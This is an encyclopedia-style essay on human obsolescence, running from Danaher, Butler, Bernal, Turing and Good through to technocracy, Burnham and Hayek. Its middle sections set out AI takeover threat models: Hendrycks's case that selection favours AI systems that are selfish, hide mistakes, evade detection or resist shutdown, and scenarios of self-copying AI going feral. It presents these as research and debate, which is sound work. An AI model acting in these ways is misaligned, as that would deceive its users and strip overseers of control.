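# Human obsolescence: whether machines and technical government could absorb, sideline or replace humans

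## Four separate claims about humans and machines

Human obsolescence is a mismatch between what people can do and the standards or goals their society sets, so that people are no longer useful, or no longer used, for those goals. The term is also used loosely for various predictions about machines. The English writer Samuel Butler published an early one in 1863. Later versions came from engineers, philosophers, economists and roboticists, and the most recent from researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence. Some of these writers expected machines to replace humanity. Others expected people to become components of large technical systems, or to live comfortably with no say in how anything is run.

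Discussions of human obsolescence often shift between four different predictions. Absorption means that humans become parts of machines or machine-like systems, by merging their bodies with machines, by having their minds copied or through the way a society organises its work. Marginalisation means that humans stay alive, perhaps comfortably, but lose influence over the decisions that shape their society. Obsolescence means that humans lose their usefulness. Supersession means that machines replace humans as the dominant or only intelligent beings.

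Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. *Technocracy* (2025), a scholarly encyclopedia entry, describes Henry Ford's assembly lines as uniting worker and machine in a highly mechanised whole that was tedious and strenuous for the worker. A man on that line was about as fully absorbed into a machine as a person can be without surgery, yet the factory needed him, he could vote, and machines had not overtaken humans. Absorption might even slow obsolescence. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), John Danaher, a law lecturer in Galway who writes on the ethics of technology, suggests that people who fuse themselves with their technology could slow their loss of relevance outside work, but he doubts that this would be as practical or as pleasant as it sounds.

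A hypothetical example of marginalisation is a rich state of pensioners, where machines run the factories, the courts and the treasury, and every citizen draws a generous income and lives a long, healthy life. Elections have lapsed or change nothing. Nobody is poor, nobody has merged with anything and the population is not shrinking. The machines need not be anyone's successors either, since they could be ordinary software carrying out rules that an earlier generation wrote. In an interview for FUTURES Podcast's *Cyborg or Virtual Utopia?*, Danaher made a similar point using the Pixar film *WALL-E*, in which spaceship passengers lounge in floating chairs, eating and watching screens, while robots do everything. The pensioners have lost their economic use as well as their say, but people can lack a say and still be economically useful, as serfs did when their lords depended on their labour.

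By contrast, ordinary people gained political influence while an enormous amount of human farm labour became unnecessary. Danaher estimates in the same interview that agriculture employed over half of the population in most European countries as recently as a century ago and employs less than 5% now. Over roughly the same period, most of those countries extended the vote to all adults.

Machines could supersede humans even if the other three claims were false. Suppose a pandemic killed everyone at a time when automated factories and data centres could already maintain themselves. Machines would replace humans by default, even though people had kept their jobs, their governments and their unaltered bodies to the end. The dead would not be obsolete either, since one must still exist to count as obsolescent, as Danaher remarks in a footnote to *Technological Change and Human Obsolescence*.

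The claims may be connected, and much of the literature consists of arguments that one leads to another, for instance that people whose labour nobody needs will soon lose their political leverage. Each such causal link needs its own evidence, because job statistics do not measure political influence, and a machine can outperform every human at some task without taking charge of anything.

### Danaher's account of obsolescence

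Obsolescence is the hardest of the four ideas to define, and Danaher's paper for the philosophy journal *Techné* is a rare attempt to do so. It starts with objects. An object is obsolete when it is no longer useful or used, and usefulness depends on some goal. A thirty-year-old computer may still run its word processor well but be obsolete because software, networks and rival machines have changed. Nobody could discover this by examining the old computer alone.

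Danaher applies the idea to people. Each person has cognitive, emotional and physical capacities, partly innate and partly trained. Economic, political, social and personal forces set the standards that those capacities have to meet. A person is obsolete relative to a given standard when their capacities do not meet it. This usually follows a decline, but someone who never met the standard can also be obsolete. Danaher means this as a neutral description and rejects the idea that a life has value only so long as it is useful in this sense.

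His main example is the human "computer", a person who did calculations for a living before electronic machines. The Christian Science Monitor's *Before computers, there were these humans*, a review of David Alan Grier's history of the trade, says the occupation lasted two centuries, ending in the mid-twentieth century. Many of the workers were women, and one scientist measured the effort a calculation took in "girl hours".

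The best-known group of human computers worked at Langley, the aeronautics laboratory in Virginia that later became part of NASA. *When the Computer Wore a Skirt* (McLennan and Gainer, 2012) traces the group from a pool of five women in 1935 to a department that had trained about 400 by 1946. The women read pressure measurements off photographic film from wind-tunnel tests, ran the calculations with slide rules and desk calculators, and plotted the results on graph paper. According to a 1942 report, they did more in a morning than an engineer alone could finish in a day. Electronic computers later raised the expected speed beyond what a person could match, and the occupation disappeared even though the women were no worse at arithmetic than before.

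An episode from 1962 shows how much human obsolescence depends on the goal. As NASA prepared for John Glenn's orbital flight, it had a worldwide network of tracking stations linked to IBM computers. NASA's *Katherine G. Johnson* relates Johnson's recollection that Glenn asked for her to run the same equations by hand on a desktop calculator before he would fly. Human computers were already being replaced for producing trajectories in bulk, but Glenn still needed one to reassure him that the new machines were right.

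Danaher identifies three ways people become obsolete. Their own capacities can decline through accident, illness or age. The standards can change while the person stays the same, as happened to farm workers when societies industrialised and to Catholic priests as the Church lost influence. Or rivals can improve, which is how human computers became obsolete. These mechanisms often combine. If driverless cars turn out to be safer and cheaper than human drivers (Danaher calls these "big caveats"), employers will replace their drivers because a better rival exists. Public opinion may then shift until driving one's own car seems as irresponsible as driving drunk, so that the rival's improvement changes the standard for everyone, including people who never drove for a living.

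How much a person suffers when a machine takes over their work depends on how fast the change comes, whether they can retrain and whether society can find another use for them. Langley's human computers were fortunate in all three respects. The laboratory's parent agency acquired a Bell electronic computer in 1947, yet Langley was still hiring human computers twenty years later, so the change took up much of a working life. Programming the new machines required people who understood the calculations, and the women took on that work. When NASA closed the segregated office for Black women in 1958, Dorothy Vaughan, who led the office, moved with many of its staff to a new computing division and became an expert FORTRAN programmer, as Margot Lee Shetterly recounts in a short biography of her.

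Langley was less adaptable than its employees. It had classed its computers as "subprofessional", with a starting salary of $1,440 in the 1940s, while men with similar qualifications often started as junior engineers at $2,600. Christine Darden, whom Langley hired as a computer in 1967, spent five years without promotion before transferring to research on sonic booms and eventually becoming an engineer. McLennan and Gainer report that many of the women made long careers at the laboratory, but they don't count those who left when the work ran out. The case shows that an occupation can disappear without great harm to its workers. It is weaker evidence that this usually happens, and weaker still that it would happen if the change took three years instead of twenty-five.

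### Whether people can become obsolete at everything

Danaher then sorts cases of obsolescence along two scales. Obsolescence is actual when a person's capacities demonstrably fall short, and perceived when the person or others merely believe they do. It is narrow when it affects a few skills, and general when it affects a broad range of them, conceivably all. Neither distinction is sharp, but combining them gives four forms, listed here with Danaher's verdict on each and an example.

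| | Actual | Perceived |
|---|---|---|
| **General** | Uncertain (a person in a persistent vegetative state) | Plausible and coherent (old people whom others assume to have nothing left to contribute) |
| **Narrow** | Plausible, and history confirms it (human computers) | Plausible, and history confirms it (older workers wrongly thought unable to do a particular job) |

The doubtful cell matters most because it corresponds to the popular fear that machines will leave people with nothing to do. Danaher gives two reasons to doubt that this is possible. First, people could become obsolete in general only if they had a finite stock of purposes that machines could exhaust, and people keep inventing new ones. Second, some activities are valuable in themselves, such as spending an evening with friends. Bookkeeping is different, because a firm that employs a bookkeeper wants the books kept and will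 use whatever keeps them best.

Chess is the standard illustration. Jacobs, in *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules*, gives the program Stockfish a rating of about 3653, nearly 800 points above the peak of Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the strongest human player in history. Under the usual rating formula, a player 800 points behind should score about one point in a hundred games. People still play chess. *Chess.com Reaches 250 Million Members* (2026), an announcement by the largest chess website, reports growth from 100 million members in December 2022 to 250 million early in 2026, although a running total of sign-ups overstates how many people play. In November 2026 Gukesh Dommaraju and Javokhir Sindarov, both 20, began a world championship match that The Straits Times' *Focus returns to the board as Gukesh Dommaraju defends chess world title* (2026) describes as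 the youngest in the game's history. The prize fund was $2.5 million, according to Business Standard's *Gukesh vs Sindarov World Chess Championship 2026* (2026).

Machines have changed how people play chess. Jacobs writes that top players recite their first 10 to 20 moves from memory after checking them with engines, and that draws have become more common. He also describes Carlsen giving up the defence of his classical title and promoting a variant with shuffled starting positions, which make memorised lines largely useless. Human chess survives partly because its rules ban engines during play. Employers have no comparable reason to exclude machines that outperform people.

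Danaher writes that humans are strictly speaking obsolete at chess, but shortly afterwards he writes that the idea of obsolescence makes no sense when applied to games. His own definition resolves this conflict, since people are obsolete if the goal is to find the best move but not if the goal is to play.

The same distinction limits the argument. It gives good reason to think that people will always have something worth doing, but no reason to think that anyone else will need them to do it. A world in which machines do every instrumental task better and more cheaply, while people play chess and see their friends, is coherent. Anyone who lives by selling their labour would have cause to worry about it.

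Danaher comes close to conceding this. In the paper's abstract he calls actual general obsolescence "not a coherent concept", but in the body he marks it only as uncertain, for three reasons. First, a catastrophic injury can leave an individual unable to do anything, though such cases are rare and technology seldom causes them. Second, societies may fail to make room for the new purposes people could in principle find. Where institutions tie income and respect to employment, people the economy does not need may be obsolete in practice. Marxists have long called such groups "surplus populations". Third, people can fall behind others even in pursuits they value for their own sake. For example, someone may enjoy solving Sudoku puzzles less beside a neighbour with an enhanced brain.

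That last worry comes from the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who thinks this kind of obsolescence would do great harm, whereas Danaher thinks a society could learn to welcome it. The failure of institutions is the strongest of the three reasons, because it requires only that technology change faster than the rules about who gets paid, without any injury or brain enhancement.

### Technocracy and technological determinism

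Danaher's scheme measures usefulness, but a society can find people useful without consulting them. Technocracy is rule by technical experts or procedures instead of by political choice. *Technocracy* credits the word to William Henry Smyth, a Californian engineer writing in 1919, and gives Singapore's government and the management of central banks as present-day examples. Because technocrats are people, a technocracy can marginalise most of a population without machines making any decisions.

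Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and dictates how society changes. Middlebury's *Technological Determinism*, a college reference page, splits it into the idea that culture and politics cannot influence the path of technical development and the idea that technology then organises society to further its own development. Most scholars now explain technologies as products of social choices, but Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) finds deterministic talk about AI almost everywhere else in American public life, from Senator Bernie Sanders to the people who build the systems. The disagreement affects all four claims, because a determinist who has shown that machines could absorb, sideline or replace people can easily conclude that they will.

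## The argument that machines will evolve past humans, from 1863

On 13 June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer who later became a novelist. Charles Darwin had published *On the Origin of Species* less than four years earlier, and Butler's letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, applied the theory of evolution to clocks and steam engines. Butler suggested that machines were a new kingdom of nature, as animals had once been, and that they would supersede humans: "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

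### Butler's case for the machines

Butler's short letter is partly a joke, but it contains a real argument. Machines vary and descend from one another. Butler traces them all back to the lever and treats the pocket watch as a descendant of the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. People keep building the machines that serve them well and stop building the rest, so "subservience to the use of man" plays the role that natural selection plays among plants and animals. Butler says machines are advancing with "gigantic strides" while bodies hardly change, and are acquiring a "self-regulating, self-acting power" that will do for them what intellect has done for people. Given enough time, he concludes, humans will be "the inferior race".

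The analogy is weakest on reproduction, because steam engines do not have offspring. Butler admitted in 1863 that machines were "entirely dependent upon man for even the continuance of their species", but he had a better answer by 1872, when he published *Erewhon*, a satirical novel built partly out of his newspaper pieces. In it, a traveller reaches a country that has destroyed its machinery and reads "The Book of the Machines", the treatise that persuaded it to do so. The treatise argues that red clover has a reproductive system even though it cannot breed without the bumblebee, because the bee is part of that system. It counts engineers and foundrymen as part of the steam engine's reproductive system in the same way, and adds that, like the bee, they need not care what they are helping to multiply. On consciousness, it argues that machines have very little now, but so does a mollusc, and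 the higher animals developed from similar beginnings.

Butler argues that this can happen without any machine rebelling, because people are paid to stoke, oil and mend engines, and more of them do so every year. People will eventually be to machines "what the horse and the dog are to man". Machines will need people to feed, repair and build them, so he expects them to treat people kindly and probably leave them better off than in their "present wild state". He still calls for "war to the death" and the destruction of every machine, and adds that anyone who objects that this is impossible has just proved that the servitude has begun. The Erewhonians carry out a limited version of this plan. After years of arguing over a mangle popular with washerwomen, they agree on a cutoff and destroy every invention of the previous 271 years.

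Butler's reply to the objector shows that people depend on machines, but not that machines will rule them. People could not give up wheat either, and they have cleared forests and dug canals to grow it, but wheat does not rule them. Butler's conclusion that machines will become supreme also needs his premise about self-acting power, and the engines of 1863 offered little evidence for that. He may have known this. In the preface to the novel's second edition, he denied that he was laughing at Darwin, but he described the machine chapters as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy" and hinted that their target was another book, which he declined to name.

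### Machines as extra limbs

Butler also wrote the best early reply to his own argument. The Press printed it on 29 July 1865 as *Lucubratio Ebria* (roughly, "drunken night-thoughts"). In it he writes that "a previous correspondent of this paper", Butler himself, was mistaken to treat machines as living creatures and "to anticipate their final triumph over mankind".

On this second view, machines are "extra-corporaneous limbs". An ape that picked up a stick lengthened its arm, and every tool since has extended the body in the same way. An umbrella is an organ for keeping the rain off, a pocket-book holds part of its owner's memory, and a railway train is a "seven-leagued foot which five hundred may own at once". Humans continue to evolve, with their equipment as part of them, so there is no second species to take over.

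If machines are a separate lineage, the future division is between them and all humans, but if they are limbs, it is between people who have many and people who have few. Butler argues that the chief varieties of the human race are now the rich and the poor, because a rich man in New Zealand can go to England whenever he likes, while a poor man's legs will not carry him beyond narrow limits. He proposes to rate people by the horse-power they can afford to set in motion, and calls the Rothschilds "the most astonishing organisms that the world has ever yet seen".

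The view that machines are human limbs would be hard to maintain if a machine kept working towards an end that no person wanted. If no machine ever did so, talk of a rival species would remain a figure of speech. In 1865 an engine without a stoker soon stopped, which favoured the limb view. Butler seems to have leaned that way too. In 1901 he recalled that the limb view had led him to his later theory of life and habit, which he believed "to be quite sound", and he made no such claim for the other view.

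A recent version of the limb view treats people and AI as partners in one organism. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) describes research on whether the two could become a single "evolutionary individual", a change comparable to the origin of complex cells. This comparison is less reassuring than Butler's umbrella, because it suggests that humans could merge with machines without staying in charge. Complex cells arose when one microbe took another inside it, and the descendants of the captured microbe, the mitochondria, have lost most of their genes and cannot live alone.

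### Bernal's mechanised minds

Butler described machines as limbs outside the body, and J. D. Bernal, in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), proposed building them into it. Bernal, a young British crystallographer and Marxist, thought the body was a poor way to keep a mind going. He complained that a civilised worker's limbs are "mere parasites" that consume nine-tenths of the energy in food.

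He asks the reader to imagine a physiologist who breaks his neck and must give up either his body or his life. Surgeons keep his brain alive in a short, rigid cylinder with an artificial heart, lungs and digestion, and connect its nerves to telescopes, microphones, radio receivers and mechanical hands. Living this way later becomes the normal second half of life. A person would spend between 60 and 120 years in an ordinary body, free for "dancing, poetry and love-making", then have a long and unpleasant operation and emerge as a machine directed by a mind. The brain might then last three hundred years, or perhaps a thousand.

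Bernal also argued that if surgeons can connect a nerve to an electrical instrument, they can connect it to another person's brain, by wire or radio. Minds would begin by sharing thoughts and stay linked until they worked as one compound mind, which could live indefinitely by replacing its members as they died. Bernal could not decide whether such minds would fuse into a single intelligence or multiply and come into conflict.

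"Normal man is an evolutionary dead end", he writes, but his argument for this is thin. He sees the obvious objection, that an unaltered person with good enough instruments could do whatever the brain in the cylinder does, and replies that the human physical and mental make-up must become the limit sooner or later. Yet the cylinder contains the same brain with the same mental make-up. Only the linking of brains gives his mechanised people something that a person at a control panel lacks. (The roboticist Hans Moravec later avoided this difficulty by proposing to move the mind off the brain altogether.)

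Bernal imagines that most people would not take part. A class of scientists, technicians and sympathisers, perhaps ten per cent of the world's population, would transform themselves and leave for space. The rest would keep the Earth, well fed and contented, while rulers trained in psychology maintained "a perfect docility under the appearance of perfect freedom". The planet would become "a human zoo", managed so well that its inhabitants would not notice. Bernal also says there may not be room for both kinds, in which case the "better organized beings" would have to reduce the numbers of the others. He gives the scheme, or something like it, about an even chance.

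Bernal saw two obstacles to this. Science needs factory labour and a constant supply of clever recruits from the general population, and scientists feel part of humanity and would be shocked at the idea of abandoning it. He expected both obstacles to weaken with time. In the terms of this report, he forecast absorption for a minority and marginalisation for everyone else. Machines are never a party to the conflict. Bernal expected people to create artificial life one day, but he assumed they would use it as a tool and not allow it "to evolve freely except for experimental purposes". The main dispute later became whether makers can keep that kind of control.

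### Turing and Good

In 1951 Alan Turing, a mathematician who helped found computer science, gave a talk called *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio programme from Manchester. He described a machine that would learn from experience under a human teacher. If such machines were possible, he thought, intellectuals would fear for their jobs, but they would have plenty to do in trying to keep their intelligence "up to the standard set by the machines". But the machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", because they would not die and could grow cleverer by talking to one another. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control", Turing said, referring listeners to Butler's *Erewhon*.

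Turing borrowed Butler's conclusion but not his mechanism of selection and a growing number of people tending machines. In his talk, machines pull ahead because what they learn accumulates, whereas much of what a person learns dies with them. This is a better reason than Butler had for expecting machines to outthink people, but it doesn't show that machines would control them, since clever people often take orders from less clever ones.

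In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, took the argument further in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Unlike Butler, Good wanted such a machine to arrive, and the paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man" depends on building one early. Gizmodo calls the paper's best-known passage "a simple and elegant proof". It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again, and there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

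The passage is not quite a proof. Good's definition implies that the machine would be a better designer than any human, but not that improvements would keep coming quickly, because each one might be harder to find than the last. An explosion requires every generation's gain in design skill to outweigh the added difficulty of the next design, and Good asserts this without showing it. He also thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. SuperintelligenceRecord's *I. J. Good*, an entry on a website that tracks such predictions, lists that forecast as incorrect. The missed date does not weaken his argument, which concerns what happens after the machine exists.

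Butler argued that machines would be kind to people because they needed people to design, build and repair them. Good's argument weakens that reason, because a machine that designs its own successors no longer needs people for the design work. It would still need them to make chips and run power stations, until machines did those jobs too.

### Do the conditions for natural selection hold?

Butler had only a loose notion of selection, and Turing and Good did without one. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety in California, brought selection back in a modern form in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for evolution by natural selection, none of which refers to genes or living things. Individuals must differ (variation), later versions must tend to resemble earlier ones (retention), and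 some variants must spread faster than others (differential fitness).

AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions of variation, retention and differential fitness. They vary because many developers build them and customers adapt them to different jobs, although they vary less when most products rest on a few underlying models. Traits can be retained without machines giving birth, because developers who train a new system from scratch still reuse the designs, data and training methods that worked before. Fitness differs because companies copy some systems a million times and withdraw others. The conditions hold because people design, buy and switch off machines, so these activities do not exempt machines from them.

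Hendrycks then argues that the traits that spread will be bad ones. He calls them "selfish", a word he applies to behaviour, not motives. A liver fluke has no plan when it drives an ant up a blade of grass to be eaten, but this behaviour spreads flukes and harms the ant. An AI agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law", so it will tend to earn more and find more buyers. A system that only seems useful may sell as well as one that is. A system built into a firm's daily operations is disruptive to switch off, so it survives. Such differences could add up quickly, because software can go through many generations in one human generation. Hendrycks concedes that unselfish systems might turn out to be the fittest, or that humans might always control what makes a system fit, but he thinks both unlikely by default. He expects AIs to end up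 like "an invasive species", with humans as a displaced second class.

The weak link is between the conditions and the traits. Hendrycks supports the conditions with the Price equation, a general formula for how the average level of a trait changes. When copying is faithful it reduces to this:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is the trait, w is the number of copies an individual leaves, a bar marks an average, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. Suppose half of all AI agents have a habit of hiding their mistakes. If each agent with the habit leads to 1.2 new agents and each agent without it leads to 1.0, the habit's share rises from 50% to about 55% in one round. If customers notice the habit and drop the product, so that each agent with it leads to 0.8 new agents, the share falls to about 44%. Lewontin's conditions hold in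 both cases and guarantee that some traits will spread, but which ones spread depends on what makes a system likely to be copied.

Hendrycks does offer historical evidence about the direction. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that its engineers could inspect. The systems that replaced such programs learn for themselves and are far harder to understand, and researchers who used to talk of "designing" AI now talk of "steering" it. Developers gave up transparency to get performance. This shows how buyers who choose for one trait can lose another they would have liked to keep, but it does not show selection for selfishness.

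### Dogs, weeds and runaways

Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, philosophers at Ghent and Groningen, published the fullest reply in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025. They started out with different views, and in a forum post also called *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry describes a "somewhat competitive collaboration" with a co-author much more worried about AI than he is.

Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that Lewontin's conditions are only a minimum, and that a process can meet them while being barely Darwinian. In the standard biological case, variation comes from blind copying errors, changes are small, and traits pass from parent to offspring. AI developers make large changes on purpose and borrow ideas freely from competitors, so lineages mix. Above all, developers have some idea of what a change will do before they make it. Domestication is a better comparison, because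 people decided which wolves and then which dogs would breed, and they favoured friendliness and obedience. A gene for tameness is "selfish" in the technical sense that it spreads, but that does not make the tame dog selfish. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks reaches the conclusion that machines will be selfish only by conflating different definitions of natural selection.

They add that fierce competition need not reward dangerous products, and compare AI with aviation and nuclear power. Hendrycks also cites aviation, but he emphasizes regulation. He reports that deaths in American commercial flying fell by 95% over twenty years and credits a regulator that must approve each aircraft before it enters service. Both views can be right, because airlines compete hard but cannot hide a crash, and an authority can ground the fleet.

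This is a strong reply to Hendrycks but a weaker one to Butler, who compared machines to domestic animals from the start. He held that machines were selected for "subservience to the use of man", and thought this would lead to human servitude anyway, because people would come to depend on machines that served them so well. The example of dogs does not test that idea, because no society has relied on dogs to run its food supply.

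The comparison with dogs works as a reply to Hendrycks only under certain conditions, and breeding has not always met them. Breeders can select only for traits they can detect. For centuries Asian farmers weeded their rice fields by hand, pulling up whatever did not look like rice, and one of the weeds, barnyard grass, came to look like rice, which no farmer wanted. An AI developer who removes every system caught deceiving its users similarly risks keeping the systems that deceive without being caught. Breeders may also have aims that other people don't share. Some bred dogs to fight, and an AI agent that is perfectly docile towards its owner can likewise do a great deal of harm to everyone else.

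The most important condition is control of reproduction. A dog breeder decides which animals have offspring, but a doctor fighting an infection can only kill bacteria, and the survivors multiply, which is why antibiotics lead to resistance. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry notes that centuries of effort have eradicated just one human disease, smallpox. An off switch therefore gives much less protection than it appears to. People who can also decide what gets copied are in the breeder's position. If systems could copy themselves onto other computers, people with only the switch would be in the doctor's position, and each shutdown would favour the systems that were hardest to shut down. Boudry and Friederich accept that the danger to human societies could be grave if superintelligent systems went feral and reproduced without supervision.

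The scientists Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry think that this may be closer than Boudry does. In April 2026 they published a paper on "evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute whose researchers took part, summarises their warning that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge, with risks that evolutionary biology can help to explain and reduce. Szathmáry is known for work on the major transitions in evolution, such as the origin of complex cells. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight such transitions in nearly four billion years, and says that evolvable AI might bring another.

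The paper distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without human direction. It also argues that evolvable systems could become dangerous well before they reach human-level intelligence. Viruses, for example, do enormous damage with no intelligence. Unlike Good's route to supersession, which needs a brilliant machine, this one needs only a machine that copies itself, varies and is hard to remove. The abstract, quoted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, calls for regulation to avoid "a harmful coevolutionary arms race". Boudry welcomes the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios, which resembles his own between domestication and blind evolution, but thinks the ecosystem scenario is further off than the paper suggests.

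Neither label quite fits a company whose AI systems design, test and choose their own successors, because the systems have not escaped and the selection is deliberate. Boudry and Friederich themselves expect that self-improving AIs may one day supply the foresight that human engineers supply now. The company would still formally control reproduction, because it could refuse to run the successors. Whether it refused would depend more on what its competitors did than on evolution.

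## Government by engineers and by computers, from the 1920s

In a 1909 debate, excerpted in *Max Weber on Bureaucratization in 1909*, the German sociologist Max Weber described bureaucracy as a machine made of officials, cheaper and more precise than any other, and called its advance irresistible. In his later account of bureaucracy, trained officials work full time within a hierarchy. Each has a fixed area of authority, keeps written files and applies the same general rules to everyone. Sager and Rosser (2021), in *Weberian Bureaucracy*, call this an ideal type, meaning a simplified model for comparing real offices.

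Weber's *Bureaucracy*, a chapter of his posthumous *Economy and Society*, explains why nobody can do without a bureaucracy once it exists. Its work depends on specialised training and habits of coordination that outsiders cannot improvise, so a stoppage brings chaos. Revolutionaries who burn the files achieve little, because officials and the public are used to following the rules. The bureaucracy will also work for anyone who gets control of it, so an invading army need only replace the top officials. Bismarck had spent years making his ministers wholly dependent on him, and was surprised to see them carry on calmly after he resigned.

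Butler had argued that people who could not give up their machines were already the machines' servants. Weber rejected the equivalent claim that officials had power because they were indispensable. If that were so, he argued, slaves would have been powerful wherever an economy ran on their labour. He thought officials got their power from their knowledge, which made a king or a parliament a "dilettante" beside them, and that they protected this advantage with secrecy. The Prussian administration, for example, ignored Frederick the Great's decrees abolishing serfdom. On this account, rulers lose control of an administration when they cannot check what it does, which is why some set their experts to watch one another.

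### Prices in units of energy

Thorstein Veblen, an American economist, thought engineers had a similar hold over industry without knowing it. In *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921), a collection of essays from the magazine *The Dial*, he argued that businessmen deliberately idle factories to keep goods scarce and protect their profits. He called this "sabotage", a word newspapers used only for the actions of strikers. He thought only engineers understood how the industrial system fitted together, so a fairly small number of them could halt it by walking out and could then run it for everyone's benefit. But in the last essay, "A Memorandum on a Practicable Soviet of Technicians", he told the owners that they were safe for the time being because engineers were well fed and content to take orders, which left them, like Weber's slaves, indispensable but with little power.

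Eleven years later the Depression gave the idea a mass audience. Howard Scott, who presented himself as an engineer and had known Veblen in New York, led a group that used offices at Columbia University to survey the energy and labour used by North American industry. The group called its programme Technocracy. It argued that machines had raised output so fast that wages could no longer distribute it, because factories needed fewer workers and people without work could not buy what the factories made.

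The technocrats proposed replacing money with energy accounting. Engineers would measure how much energy the continent could devote to production in a year and how much each product took to make. The government would issue certificates for the total. According to American Heritage's *Howard Scott and His Technocratic Utopia*, every citizen would get an equal share, and unspent certificates would expire at the end of the year so that nobody could build up capital. *The Technocrats' Magazine* (1933) promoted the same scheme, in which saving would upset the balance between the power available and the goods people took. If a coat took twice as much energy to make as a pair of shoes, it would cost twice as many units.

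The plan would have removed much of the harm in what Danaher calls obsolescence, by giving people an income that did not depend on their employer's need for them. But its prices would have reflected only the energy needed to provide a good, and not the scarcity of anything else. A front-row seat at a theatre takes no more energy to provide than one at the back, so both would cost the same, and the theatre would need some other way to decide who sat where. The same problem would arise with a house by the sea, a gifted surgeon's time or any metal that was rare but easy to smelt. Somebody would have had to ration these things, and Scott was vague about who would do it.

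He was less vague about the rewards. Harold Loeb, one of his associates, promised a working week of about four days, at about four hours a day. *Technocracy Movement*, an encyclopedia entry, gives the promised income as $20,000 a year for every citizen. In 1929, the last good year before the crash, total US output was roughly $860 per person.

Public enthusiasm lasted from about June 1932 to January 1933. *Denouement*, a Simon Fraser University page on the movement's decline, reports that John Van Deventer, editor of the trade journal *Iron Age*, found the Energy Survey full of errors. Scott had claimed that output per worker in the iron industry had risen 650-fold in fifty years, when the true figure was 23-fold. He had also claimed that flour workers each produced 30,000 barrels a day, sixty times the real number. Economists were scornful, and the national radio address Scott gave on 13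 January 1933 to answer his critics went badly. Columbia withdrew its support and the group split. Scott carried on with an organisation whose officers wore matching grey suits and saluted him in public.

Nobody tried energy accounting, so the collapse of the technocracy movement is poor evidence about how the system would have worked. The episode does bear on Weber's worry about experts. The technocrats asked for power on the strength of figures that a politician without technical training could not have judged, but the editor of a trade paper could. Scott had no administration behind him and no way to keep the figures secret.

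### Burnham's managers

James Burnham, an American philosopher who had recently broken with Trotskyism, believed that the experts were taking over without any such campaign. *The Theory of the Managerial Revolution* (Burnham, 1941), published in *Partisan Review*, condensed his book of the same year. He argued that rule by managers, rather than socialism, was replacing capitalism. In a passage that Walford quotes in *The Managers*, he defined managers as the people who already direct the technical side of production, whoever legally owns the plant. In future the state would own the plants, and the managers would control the state. Burnham saw the process as most advanced in the Soviet Union, nearly as far along in Nazi Germany and just beginning in Roosevelt's New Deal.

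In his 1946 reply, *Second Thoughts on James Burnham*, George Orwell granted that the theory was plausible and that Burnham had probably been "more right than wrong" about recent history. But Burnham had also used the theory to make specific forecasts, and Orwell compared each forecast with the news when Burnham made it.

| Written | Forecast | News at the time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | Germany wins, and attacks the Soviet Union only after beating Britain | Germany had overrun western Europe | Germany attacked in June 1941 with Britain undefeated, and lost |
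| Late 1941 | The Soviet Union is breaking in two | German troops were in the suburbs of Moscow | It held together and won |
| Early 1944 | The Soviet Union will side with Japan to prevent its total defeat | The two countries had just signed a treaty | It declared war on Japan in August 1945 |
| Winter 1944–45 | The Soviet Union is close to conquering all Eurasia | Soviet armies were advancing fast | It stopped in central Europe |

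Orwell wrote that each time, Burnham was predicting "a continuation of the thing that is happening". He blamed this on power worship, which makes whoever is winning look invincible. He thought power worship was common among intellectuals because many of them would have liked to be managers themselves.

That is a claim about Burnham's motives, and Orwell admitted that the failed forecasts did not disprove the theory. He had two better arguments. First, Burnham had assumed that a society run from above would be more efficient. But Germany lost largely because it attacked the Soviet Union while still fighting Britain, and Orwell thought mistakes that large were most likely where public opinion has no power. Second, Burnham had reasoned that because a few people had always ruled the rest, they always would. Orwell replied that hierarchy once had a practical justification, since somebody had to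 do the drudgery if anyone was to have leisure, but that machines had removed that justification. This argument shows that equality had become technically possible, but not that it would come about.

Orwell's own forecasts were mixed. He called capitalism "obviously doomed", but it survived. He also said that the Soviet regime would either democratise or perish, and it fell 45 years later. Managers run most large companies today, but shareholders can still dismiss them, and in the Soviet Union the Communist Party gave them orders. Burnham had inferred that managers would be in charge because they were needed, which is the kind of inference Weber warned against.

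### What a planner cannot know

Scott and Burnham both assumed that experts at the centre could run an economy if they had the authority. The Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) disagreed in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. He argued that no one mind ever has all the facts about resources, techniques and people's wants, because they are scattered in fragments, often contradictory, among millions of people. If one mind did have them all, he wrote, working out the best use of everything would be a matter of pure logic.

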